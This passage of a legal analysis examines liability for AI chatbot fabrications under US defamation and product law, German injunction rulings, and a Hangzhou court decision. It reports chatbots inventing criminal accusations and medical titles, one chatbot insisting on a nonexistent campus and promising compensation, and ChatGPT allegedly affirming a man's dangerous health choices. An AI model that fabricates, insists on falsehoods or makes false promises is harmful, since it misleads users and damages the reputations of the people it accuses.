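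Plaintiffs say that a chatbot's answer is the company's own creation. Baughman makes this argument in *Defamation by chatbot*, using Wolf River as an example, though she has an interest in it as Starbuck's lawyer. Volokh, who has no such stake, agrees. In his post *Large Libel Models*, he writes that Google could be liable under American law for its AI's output even where it would not be for search results. Google did not raise Section 230 in the motion that Adams decided.

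Developers can argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's question. A search engine shows extracts from websites and keeps its protection, so a program that condenses the same websites into a paragraph arguably deserves similar treatment. The argument is most persuasive when the model copies. If a local newspaper printed a false accusation about the contractor and the chatbot repeated it, someone else supplied the information.

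The Section 230 defence is least persuasive for a fabrication, because no other "provider" wrote that the contractor was convicted of fraud. Distorted summaries fall in between, because a third party wrote the article but the model supplied the false part. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded that any analysis of Section 230 immunity for AI depends closely on such technical details. A developer that finds the accusation in its training data would therefore strengthen its defence, because this evidence weakens the claim that the model fabricated the accusation.

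A federal ruling in *Bouck*, a case about advertising on a social media platform, gives plaintiffs some support. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court accepted that offering AI tools could make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten cautions that this was another decision on a motion to dismiss, that it binds no other court, and that the appeals court may never endorse it. Still, when an AI system fabricates an accusation, the plaintiffs' reading of the statute is much stronger than the defendants'.

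### The First Amendment

Developers also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their models produce. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI made this argument in *Garcia*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, writing that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She was not persuaded at that stage, but she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech.

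In a defamation case, a developer gains less from winning the argument that AI output is speech than it might expect, because the First Amendment does not fully protect false and defamatory statements. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the source of the actual malice rule for public figures, it has limited liability mainly by requiring fault. Adams applied the rule to Google's AI without first asking whether the output was speech.

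The stakes may be higher for plaintiffs. If a court held that a chatbot's output was not speech at all, a public figure could argue that *Sullivan* does not apply and that the standard is negligence, or even strict liability. Developers could reasonably reply that people use chatbots to learn about politicians and companies, and that a developer liable for every error might make its model refuse to discuss anyone. The actual malice rule exists to keep newspapers from staying silent for fear of liability, and readers lose the same information when a chatbot withholds it.

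Each side risks making an argument that helps the other. A developer that calls the output its own protected speech will find it harder to deny that it made the statement. A plaintiff who claims, as Starbuck does, that the developer engineered its model to express a political bias makes the output look more like the developer's speech, which strengthens the case for applying *Sullivan*.

Google also cited free-speech concerns in asking for tougher screening of defamation complaints. Some federal courts favour dismissing weak cases early because the cost of defending them can deter people from speaking. Adams found no Delaware authority for a stricter standard. Claims Journal (2026) notes that she left the case's novel questions undecided, so Google can raise its constitutional arguments again once there is evidence.

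### Can a known error rate amount to recklessness?

If the contractor were a public figure, could he prove actual malice by showing that the developer released the model knowing that its last fine-tuning had raised the fabrication rate from 10 to 25 per 1,000 answers?

Defamation law defines recklessness more narrowly than everyday language, in which this training choice might well be reckless. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. The training choice made fabrications two and a half times as common, but at 25 per 1,000 answers, or 2.5%, any one answer is still unlikely to contain one. Someone who knows only that rate has no reason to think a particular answer is false.

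A general rate of fabrication can therefore prove carelessness without proving actual malice, and to that extent *Walters* was right. Volokh similarly argued in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* that a company could be liable for actual malice if it learned of a specific falsehood and failed to stop its program from repeating it, and that private plaintiffs could sue for negligent design.

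But the percentage depends on which answers one counts. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, o4-mini got 76% of its answers wrong, so anyone who had seen that result knew that a specific answer to that kind of question was more likely to be false than true. A developer could learn something similar about accusations. Suppose its tests showed that 20 of every 1,000 answers about private people accused someone of a crime, and that 15 of those 20 were false. The overall error rate could still be only 25 per 1,000, but the developer would know that three in four of its model's accusations were false. If it released the model without any check on accusations, a plaintiff could argue with some force that the developer had serious doubts about each accusation.

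Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* decided this argument, and it faces at least two objections. Nobody at the company sees the statement before the customer does, so nobody there doubts that particular statement. A plaintiff could also choose the category afterwards, narrowing it until the error rate passed 50%. Courts could limit this by counting only categories the developer had measured or discussed before the statement appeared, and by requiring proof that the results reached the people who approved the release.

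The most serious objection is that such a rule would reward ignorance, because a developer that tests for false accusations gains knowledge that can be used against it and could avoid this by not testing. Existing law partly answers this objection. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not enough to establish actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A developer that cancelled a test because its engineers expected bad results would come close to deliberate avoidance, whereas one that never thought of the test would not.

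A known rise in the rate may still be useful as supporting evidence. Adams notes that plaintiffs can use circumstantial evidence to help prove actual malice, including the defendant's motive and its refusal to acknowledge known errors. A message in which a manager chose the less accurate version because users preferred its confident tone would help the contractor's lawyers explain why the company later ignored his complaint, but it would be unlikely to win the case by itself.

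### What changes once the person complains

The fabrication rate becomes much less important once a complaint gives the developer specific information. If the contractor writes that he has no conviction, and a month later the chatbot tells another customer that he does, the dispute is about why nobody checked the claim or blocked it. The developer could have blocked it with a name filter within hours. The contractor's lawyers would not need to prove that different training would have prevented the repetition.

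Volokh thinks that continued publication after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough to show actual malice. In his account, the company's knowledge counts, not the program's. Developers can answer that a complaint doesn't prove a statement false, since a contractor who really had gone to prison for fraud could write the same letter. A company that blocked every unwelcome statement on request would help dishonest people hide their records.

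In newspaper cases, courts generally treat a subject's denial as weak evidence of malice when the reporter has a source she trusts. But a chatbot's developer that looks for a source and finds none has nothing to weigh against the denial. The developer only has to search for the conviction, which a person could do in an afternoon, and doesn't have to accept the contractor's word without checking.

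Notice comes too late for the first false statement, and it may not cover a new accusation, such as the shooting claim in *Starbuck*. If a name filter fails to block the old accusation, the developer could argue that the filter was a reasonable precaution. Failed precautions are usually evidence against recklessness, even if better ones were available.

### What a private plaintiff can do with training evidence

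The contractor is a private person, so he probably needs to prove only negligence to recover ordinary damages. Obscure people like him are more exposed to fabrication than public figures, who must prove more than negligence.

The contractor should begin with an expert who can testify, as no one did for Walters, that a better training method was feasible and that the developer's own files recorded the difference. The developer would reply that the alternative method left more questions unanswered, and that its own precautions matched or exceeded those of its competitors. Unlike Walters, the contractor would have an answer to that testimony, and a jury might have to choose between the experts.

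The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the fabricated sentence. Compared with the other training recipe, the probability of causation is 52%, barely above the 50% he must exceed, and the developer would dispute every number used to calculate it. A claim based on a missing check may be easier to prove. If the developer should have withheld any accusation of crime that lacked a supporting document, the plaintiff would have to show that this check would have caught the accusation against him, and it would hardly matter why the model fabricated it.

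Finally, the plaintiff must prove a loss. Walters claimed none, while Wolf River points to cancelled contracts. The contractor could call the customer to testify that he hired someone else because of the chatbot's answer. Some states also accept other kinds of injury. Google argued that Tennessee law applied to Starbuck's claims and that he had not adequately alleged damages. Adams found that his account of emotional distress was enough under that law, even though Tennessee does not let courts presume damages.

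In states that allow presumed damages, the contractor may be able to recover them without proving actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a construction contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A customer's question about whom to hire for a repair is closer to that credit report than to a dispute over the finances of a national gun-rights group. But the accusation here is of a criminal conviction, and the developer would argue that crime is always a matter of public concern.

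## Courts outside the United States

Walters lost in Georgia partly because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. In Germany, a court can order a company to stop making a false statement without asking whether it was careless. Since September 2025, German courts have issued such orders against xAI, Google and a cosmetic clinic. In China, a plaintiff sued for money instead, and the court dismissed the claim after finding that the company had taken reasonable care.

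### Injunctions and damages in German law

To get an injunction, the claimant has to show that a statement unlawfully infringes a protected right and that the defendant may repeat it. German law protects reputation as part of the personality right, which companies also have. A single infringement normally establishes the risk of repetition, and the defendant can usually remove that risk only by signing a promise to pay a penalty for any repeat. Fault is irrelevant, as the regional court in Munich confirmed (LG München I, 2026).

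Section 823 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, allows damages only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently, so evidence about training matters mainly when the claimant seeks damages. None of the claimants in the German cases below did. Apart from the costs of the lawsuits, the only money any of them sought was the €260 a consumer association had spent on a warning letter.

In an injunction case, the contractor would need to show only that the chatbot generated the accusation against him and might do so again. He would avoid his hardest problem, showing a 52% chance that another training recipe would have prevented the accusation. He would probably not have to prove that he has no conviction either, because German courts generally require whoever makes a damaging factual claim to prove it.

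### What Google's AI Overview said about two publishers

The Munich case, number 26 O 869/26, concerned a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme). On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". According to the overview, the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to avoid being traced. The overview also included advice not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, another version included the claim that the business sent invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember.

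Both versions linked the two publishers to other companies. A sworn statement denied any connection, and Google had no evidence of one. The overviews cited a law firm's warning, which concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers. The program had apparently merged companies with similar names, so the accusation against the publishers was fabricated even though the source was real.

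The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

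Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. The court disagreed, partly because the overview, unlike a list of links, included the answer "Yes", evidence arranged under headings and advice on what to do next. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the program's statements to Google because Google had introduced the program and controlled its algorithms.

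Google tried to use a protection that German law gives search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. The judges reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists.

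The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can navigate the internet with links alone and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the law firm, which had never mentioned them, so if Google had the search-engine protection, they might have no one to sue over a falsehood that was not obvious. For similar reasons, the court rejected Google's reliance on the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields companies that store other people's content.

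Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it helped Google. German law already holds publishers responsible for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be little use if everyone had to check all its links.

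The judge in *Walters* considered what one well-informed reader believed, whereas the Munich court asked how an ordinary user would understand the text. The Munich court's test would help the contractor more, because his customer had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

Free speech did not help Google much. The court classed some of the accusations, including the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. But these opinions rested on a false connection to other companies. The court also gave them less weight because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It considered offering AI-assisted search mainly a business activity.

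### What the court ordered

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight accusations about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary as the two overviews had presented them. It can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach and can also detain Google's managers. The court declined to limit the order to Germany and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs.

The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second was about selling subscriptions in dubious ways, which the court regarded as a conclusion readers might draw for themselves.

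Google said there was no longer any risk of repetition because machine learning had since changed the overview. This was the closest the case came to discussing training, but it did not help Google, which had signed no promise to pay a penalty. The court also found that the algorithms might produce the old accusations again. A developer that says its model's answers vary unpredictably therefore gives the claimant an argument for an injunction.

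The judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had not compared the overview with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis sympathetic to search companies, suggests that this duty to check may matter more in practice than whose statement the overview is. If higher courts decide that the duty starts with a complaint, the contractor might not get an injunction over the first accusation unless he had complained and the company had failed to act.

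The ruling is an interim injunction, which German courts grant on a lower standard of proof than a final judgment. It was not final when Google announced that it would appeal, which Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June. On 9 July, Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, still wrote that Google had indicated it would appeal. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Google said that it invests heavily in the quality of its overviews and that the vast majority are accurate. Those points would be relevant to a claim for damages, but they are not a defence to an injunction that does not require fault.

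### Hamburg and Berlin

Another German court had held an AI company responsible for its program's statements before the Munich court did. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any government money. On 23 September, in LG Hamburg (2025), case 324 O 461/25, the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop making the claim.

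The court attributed the post to xAI even though a program had written it, because xAI ran the Grok account and had adopted what appeared there. Grok also described its statements as based on facts, so users would be more inclined to believe them. A company that advertises its chatbot's accuracy may find it harder to argue that nobody takes the answers literally. The order is weaker authority than the Munich judgment, in which Google contested nearly everything, because it is short and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

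On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's AI search. In LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26 eV, the court rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over summaries that named cheaper imitations of its perfumes. It reasoned that an ordinary user understands these summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own.

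The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. Under EU trade mark law, a company is liable only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. An injunction to protect reputation has no such requirement. The facts also differed. The perfume company did not complain that Google had invented anything, since other websites did compare the perfumes with imitations. In Munich, the most damaging claims appeared on no other website. The perfume company also told the court that its case was not about a failure to act after a complaint.

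The courts disagree about how much control Google has. The Munich judges wrote that only Google can influence the program's algorithms. The Berlin judges wrote that Google has no decisive influence on the content of the summaries, which depends on what other people have published. The Munich view is more persuasive for fabrications, because other people's publications cannot explain a claim that appears in none of them. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and asks whether turning search results into sentences should be enough to make a company responsible for them. That is a reasonable question about summaries that faithfully repeat their sources, which the Munich court did not have to answer.

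Evidence about training could help settle the dispute over control. A developer that rewards its model for staying close to its sources influences what the summaries contain. The better the developer documents that work, the harder it becomes to argue that it merely passes on other people's information.

### A clinic that had not built its chatbot

On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. Its website had a chatbot that answered patients' questions and booked appointments. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were, although neither had completed specialist training of that kind. It later gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

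The regional consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition. Aesthetify replied that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own website texts, none of which contained the false titles. Aesthetify said those texts were in a searchable database, so this "training" was closer to retrieval. The clinic also argued that nobody could tell whether the false answer came from the wording of the question, bad training data or missing safeguards.

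CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) explains that the clinic would be responsible even if the chatbot had contained only correct data, so the court did not need to find out whether the data was wrong. The judges regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to communicate with patients. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist). The court took this as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot.

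The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if it had been liable only for failing to take precautions. Patients considering surgery will ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent some, and it could have added the filter before launch. This part of the reasoning would be useful to claimants elsewhere, because they could point to a specific, cheap precaution against a foreseeable fabrication without having to compare training methods.

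The ruling suggests that the contractor could seek an injunction against the home-repair website as well as the developer. The website is a deployer, and its lack of control over the model's training would not necessarily protect it. But his claim would concern harm to his reputation, whereas the Hamm case concerned a business misleading customers about itself. The court also left open whether a loaded question would change the result, which could matter if the customer had asked why the contractor went to prison.

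The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about responsibility for chatbots. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno's post on an Oxford law blog, groups this ruling with others from Munich, Hamburg and Frankfurt, and concludes that German courts "keep arriving at the same place". That overstates the agreement, since the post does not mention Berlin. According to Vetrugno, the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle, under competition law.

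### When training evidence would matter in Germany

To get compensation for the job he lost, the contractor would have to prove negligence. Under German law, negligence means failing to take the care the situation required, which can be more than companies usually take. The developer's records could then be important evidence, because they would show that it had a safer training method and did not use it.

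Causation might be harder to prove than in the United States. German judges in ordinary civil cases must be convinced of a fact, and a probability just above 50% is generally not enough, so the contractor's 52% would probably fail. He could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the harmful act was publishing the accusation. Everyone agrees that the chatbot's answer came from the developer's system, so the training choice would then matter only to whether the developer was negligent. None of the rulings above decides whether a court would accept this argument.

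A developer's care can matter again after an injunction, because German courts fine a company for breaching one only if it was at fault. The Hamm court wrote that condition into its order. If a court forbade the developer to repeat the accusation against the contractor and the chatbot repeated it anyway, the developer would have a reasonable defence against a fine if it had installed a name filter, tested it with many differently worded questions and monitored the results, but not if it had only hoped that the next version of the model would be better.

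### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025, a user in China asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports that when the user corrected the chatbot, it insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied information from the university's website. It then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

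The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the decision to December 2025, although other accounts give January 2026. Neither side appealed. The court held that the promise of compensation was not binding, because a program cannot make its own legal commitments and the company had never indicated it would honour this one.

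The court classed the chatbot as a service, so China's strict liability for defective products did not apply, and the user had to prove that the provider was at fault for the false information. The court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no single use for which its quality could be tested, that its answers are not normally very dangerous, and that the provider cannot adequately foresee or control them. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

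The court then set out the care a provider owes. The provider has a strict duty to review its system's output for content that the law prohibits. For ordinary inaccuracies, it must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give specific, timely warnings when a question involves serious interests such as personal safety or property. It must also use industry-standard technical measures to make the service at least as reliable as the market average. According to CTILS, the court expects more in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

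This provider met the standard. It displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat. It used retrieval and several layers of safeguards, and had completed the required government security filings. The court did not expect the provider to check every answer for accuracy, considering this beyond current technology for a chatbot that can receive questions on any subject.

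The user would have lost anyway. He said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply, but offered no evidence, and the court found that the chatbot's answer had not materially affected his decision.

In Song and Wu's report, one of the court's judges argues that fault liability lets the required care rise as technology improves. That aim is sensible, but a standard based on the market average can also keep the required care low. If every major chatbot fabricated in 25 of 1,000 answers about private people, the contractor's developer could match its competitors without using a training recipe that fabricated in only 12. Neither account of the ruling mentions the provider's fabrication rate or any comparison of training methods. The court seems to have asked whether the provider used recognised safeguards, but not how well they worked.

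The ruling may also protect developers less in a case about reputation. The Hangzhou user claimed only financial loss, which the court said does not by itself show that the provider acted unlawfully. The court distinguished such loss from harm to personality rights, which include reputation. It did not decide whether a false criminal accusation would count as prohibited content, for which the duty is strict. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, sums up the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and "pragmatic on accuracy". The contractor's accusation could be treated as either illegal content or an inaccuracy.

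In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI Overview wrongly identified him as a sex offender and a concert organiser cancelled his performance. The suit ended in July 2026 without a ruling, so it did not show how a court would treat a loss this serious. In Canada's common-law provinces, a plaintiff can win defamation damages without proving negligence, but a publisher can defend itself by showing that it reported responsibly on a matter of public interest. Courts have not decided whether careful training could support that defence.

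### Does careful training protect the developer?

Evidence of care was enough to defeat the claim in Hangzhou, but it would not have been enough in the German injunction cases. Google would have had to stop making false accusations against the publishers even if it had used the best available training method.

Much of this difference arises because the Munich publishers sought an order governing Google's future conduct, while the Hangzhou user sought money. If the publishers had sought damages, Google's efforts to prevent fabrications would have become relevant in Germany too. A German court might still have required more of Google than the Hangzhou court required of the developer before it, because matching competitors' efforts does not automatically satisfy German negligence law.

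The easier claim, for an injunction, may be worth less to the contractor. It could keep the next customer from seeing the same answer, but it would not compensate him for the job he lost when the first customer read that answer and hired someone else. To recover that money under a fault rule, he would need the training records.

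## Product liability for false output

The contractor could sue over the chatbot's design instead of the sentence it produced. He would argue that the last fine-tuning made the product defective, whereas in a negligence or defamation claim he would use it as evidence that the developer was careless. Gabison and Xian point out that strict liability also helps plaintiffs because the court ignores how careful the manufacturer was, and an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. The contractor could therefore sue both the developer and the home-repair website.

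A product can be defective because one unit was badly made, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. Every customer uses the same model, so the contractor would have to challenge the design or the warnings.

### Testing the chatbot's design

Many American courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. They also require a reasonable alternative design, as does the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product-liability law. In the contractor's case, such a court would weigh 13 fewer fabrications per 1,000 answers against 60 more unanswered questions.

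A jury would need a rough estimate of the harm a fabrication does and the value of a sound answer. Suppose a sound answer is worth $2 to a customer, and one fabrication in every 100 costs its subject a $5,000 job, an average harm of $50 per fabrication. Per 1,000 answers, the other recipe would prevent 13 fabrications and $650 of harm, and it would lose at most 60 sound answers, worth $120. The contractor would easily win on those figures. But if only one fabrication in 1,000 costs its subject a job, the recipe would prevent just $65 of harm. Even if all 13 prevented fabrications were among the 60 new refusals, customers would lose 47 sound answers, worth $94, and the developer would win.

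The contractor could avoid much of this argument by proposing a check on accusations of crime instead of a different training method. The check would change the chatbot rather than the model's training, but the chatbot is the product the customer used.

California courts are more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer, which has the test results, would then have to produce evidence about those 60 unanswered questions.

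California also lets plaintiffs use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts reserve this test for products people know from everyday experience. Few customers could say how often a chatbot should be wrong, and chatbots carry warnings that they make mistakes. The contractor would do better to argue about the kind of error than its frequency, because someone who asks about a tradesman may expect an incomplete answer but not an invented conviction. One weakness of the test is that consumers expect less as fabrications become notorious, so a developer could benefit from its product's bad reputation.

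In a failure-to-warn claim, the contractor would argue that the developer knew about the rise from 10 to 25 and told nobody. Developers dispute that they have a duty to protect outsiders through warnings. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The contractor has an easier case because product law has long protected bystanders and no criminal act comes between the chatbot's answer and his loss.

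He would have difficulty showing that a warning would have changed the customer's decision. A notice that 2.5% of answers contain fabrications might not have persuaded the customer to hire him after the chatbot had just called him a convicted fraudster, but a notice beside the accusation saying that the chatbot had found no source probably would have. The 1998 restatement also puts a safer design ahead of a warning where the manufacturer can reasonably remove the risk, so a good warning would not necessarily excuse the training method.

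None of these tests spares the contractor from proving causation, where his figure is still only 52%.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A product liability claim can succeed only if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a 14-year-old boy's suicide. His mother claimed that Character.AI's chatbot app was defectively designed. The company replied that strict liability doesn't cover software because it is not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway rejected the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

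Conway treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains. Missing age checks are plainly a matter of design. The fabricated conviction is an expression, but the contractor blames it on a training recipe, which is part of the design.

An older case shows how courts might decide whether false information counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

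The developer built the mechanism that composed the false sentence, and engineers can measure how often that mechanism fails, whereas the encyclopedia's publisher printed what the authors wrote. This difference weakens the argument a developer would make, that its chatbot's answers are like the encyclopedia because the customer read words and believed them. The contractor can complain about 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers without objecting to any idea. But he still has to prove that the sentence was false and that the customer believed it, so he cannot avoid the content completely.

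Conway allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the app was defective. Futurism reports that she also let the product claims continue against Google and two of Character.AI's founders, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the defendants could not get permission for an early appeal. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

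Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) groups *Garcia* with social media addiction litigation, in which courts have looked at what a feature does instead of asking whether a whole platform is a product or a service. That approach suits chatbots because Gabison and Xian are right that software has characteristics of both a product and a service. They add that negligence may suit AI agents better as the agents become more autonomous and more like hired services.

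The question will probably come up next in California, where in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) presents that description as the central dispute.

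Google has made a more specific argument in a California suit over another suicide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, in a motion of 15 May 2026, said a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product-liability claims. Variation makes any one answer hard to predict, but people can still measure the rate of false answers over thousands of outputs. Manufacturers of many ordinary products also defend designs that fail only occasionally.

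In April 2026, a judge let the strict-liability claim continue in *Lyons*, another federal case against OpenAI. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a similar one in state court, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling is sometimes cited as progress for plaintiffs, but it concerned OpenAI's request, not the merits of the strict-liability claim.

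### Reputation and lost income

Even if a court calls the chatbot a product, product liability probably doesn't cover the contractor's loss. American product liability covers bodily injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and financial losses that result from either. A roofer who breaks his leg on a defective ladder can recover his lost wages. The contractor lost a job, but not because of a physical injury or property damage.

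Courts have two main reasons for this limit. A buyer disappointed by a product can rely on the contract of sale, and purely financial losses can spread so widely that a manufacturer could not predict its liability. Only the second reason has much force here, since the contractor had no contract with the developer. But defamation law already deals with reputation and has its own defences and rules about fault, and judges would probably suspect the contractor of using product liability to avoid them.

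### Free speech

The Constitution limits how far a plaintiff could avoid the requirements of defamation law by suing for product liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), which involved a private person and a matter of public concern, the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), it required a public figure to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress rather than defamation. A court could apply the same reasoning to a libel claim relabelled as a product claim.

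Truly strict liability for false accusations would therefore be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A design-defect test that requires a reasonable alternative is safer, since a developer that rejected a feasible and better training method has arguably been negligent. A private plaintiff might satisfy the constitutional rule by proving such a defect, but a public figure could not, because a bad design does not show that anyone seriously doubted the statement.

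The free-speech defence failed at the first stage in *Garcia*, where the harm was physical. But the appeals court in the mushroom case worried that strict liability for the contents of books would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories. A developer could make the same argument about medical information.

### Bringing the design test into defamation law

Nina Brown, a professor of communications law, made the best-known case for using product liability against chatbot defamation in her article *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). Defamation law focuses on the fault of whoever made a statement, which is awkward to apply when a program composed it. Brown argued that product liability fits better because a court can examine the company's design choices. A company could be liable if it left out reasonable safeguards that were available, which would give developers a reason to build safer chatbots.

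Her account of the developer's role is convincing, and a comparison of training recipes would supply the evidence her approach requires. The limits on recoverable harm and the constitutional fault rules are harder to overcome. Eugene Volokh's 2023 article suggests a way around both, since he thought private plaintiffs could sue for negligent design within defamation law.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that defamation never required the defendant to have written the words, only to have published them with the required fault. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory printed a transmission repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The directory company was liable for the misprint regardless of whether a person or a machine had made it.

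Dickinson would hold a language model's developer liable in two situations. The first is when a defective design led to the defamatory statement. The second is when the design was sound but the developer learned of the falsehood, had a chance to correct it and kept publishing it. He does not consider a design defective if no better one was available at the time.

This helps the contractor more than Brown's approach because the contractor's claim stays in defamation, which compensates lost reputation and lost work. To decide whether the other recipe is "superior", a court would still have to weigh its fewer fabrications against its fewer answers. The design test also can't replace the fault rules for every plaintiff. Dickinson notes that the required fault ranges from negligence to recklessness. One of his examples, the activist Robby Starbuck, would probably have to prove actual malice however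 poor the design was.

Developers could object that the proposal invites a lawsuit over every error, since an expert can nearly always describe a better model afterwards. Two requirements partly answer this objection: the better design must have existed at the time, and the plaintiff must prove causation. In an account of defamation by language models, Dickinson does not say how a plaintiff should link one sentence to one design choice.

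### The pastor's lawsuit over medical advice

A plaintiff with a physical injury avoids the problem of reputation. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

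Winters sets out his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). He began using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in June 2024, at first for general questions. A year later he had several severe dizzy spells, one while preaching. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and approved of his staying in a recliner. It later suggested that his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something dangerous".

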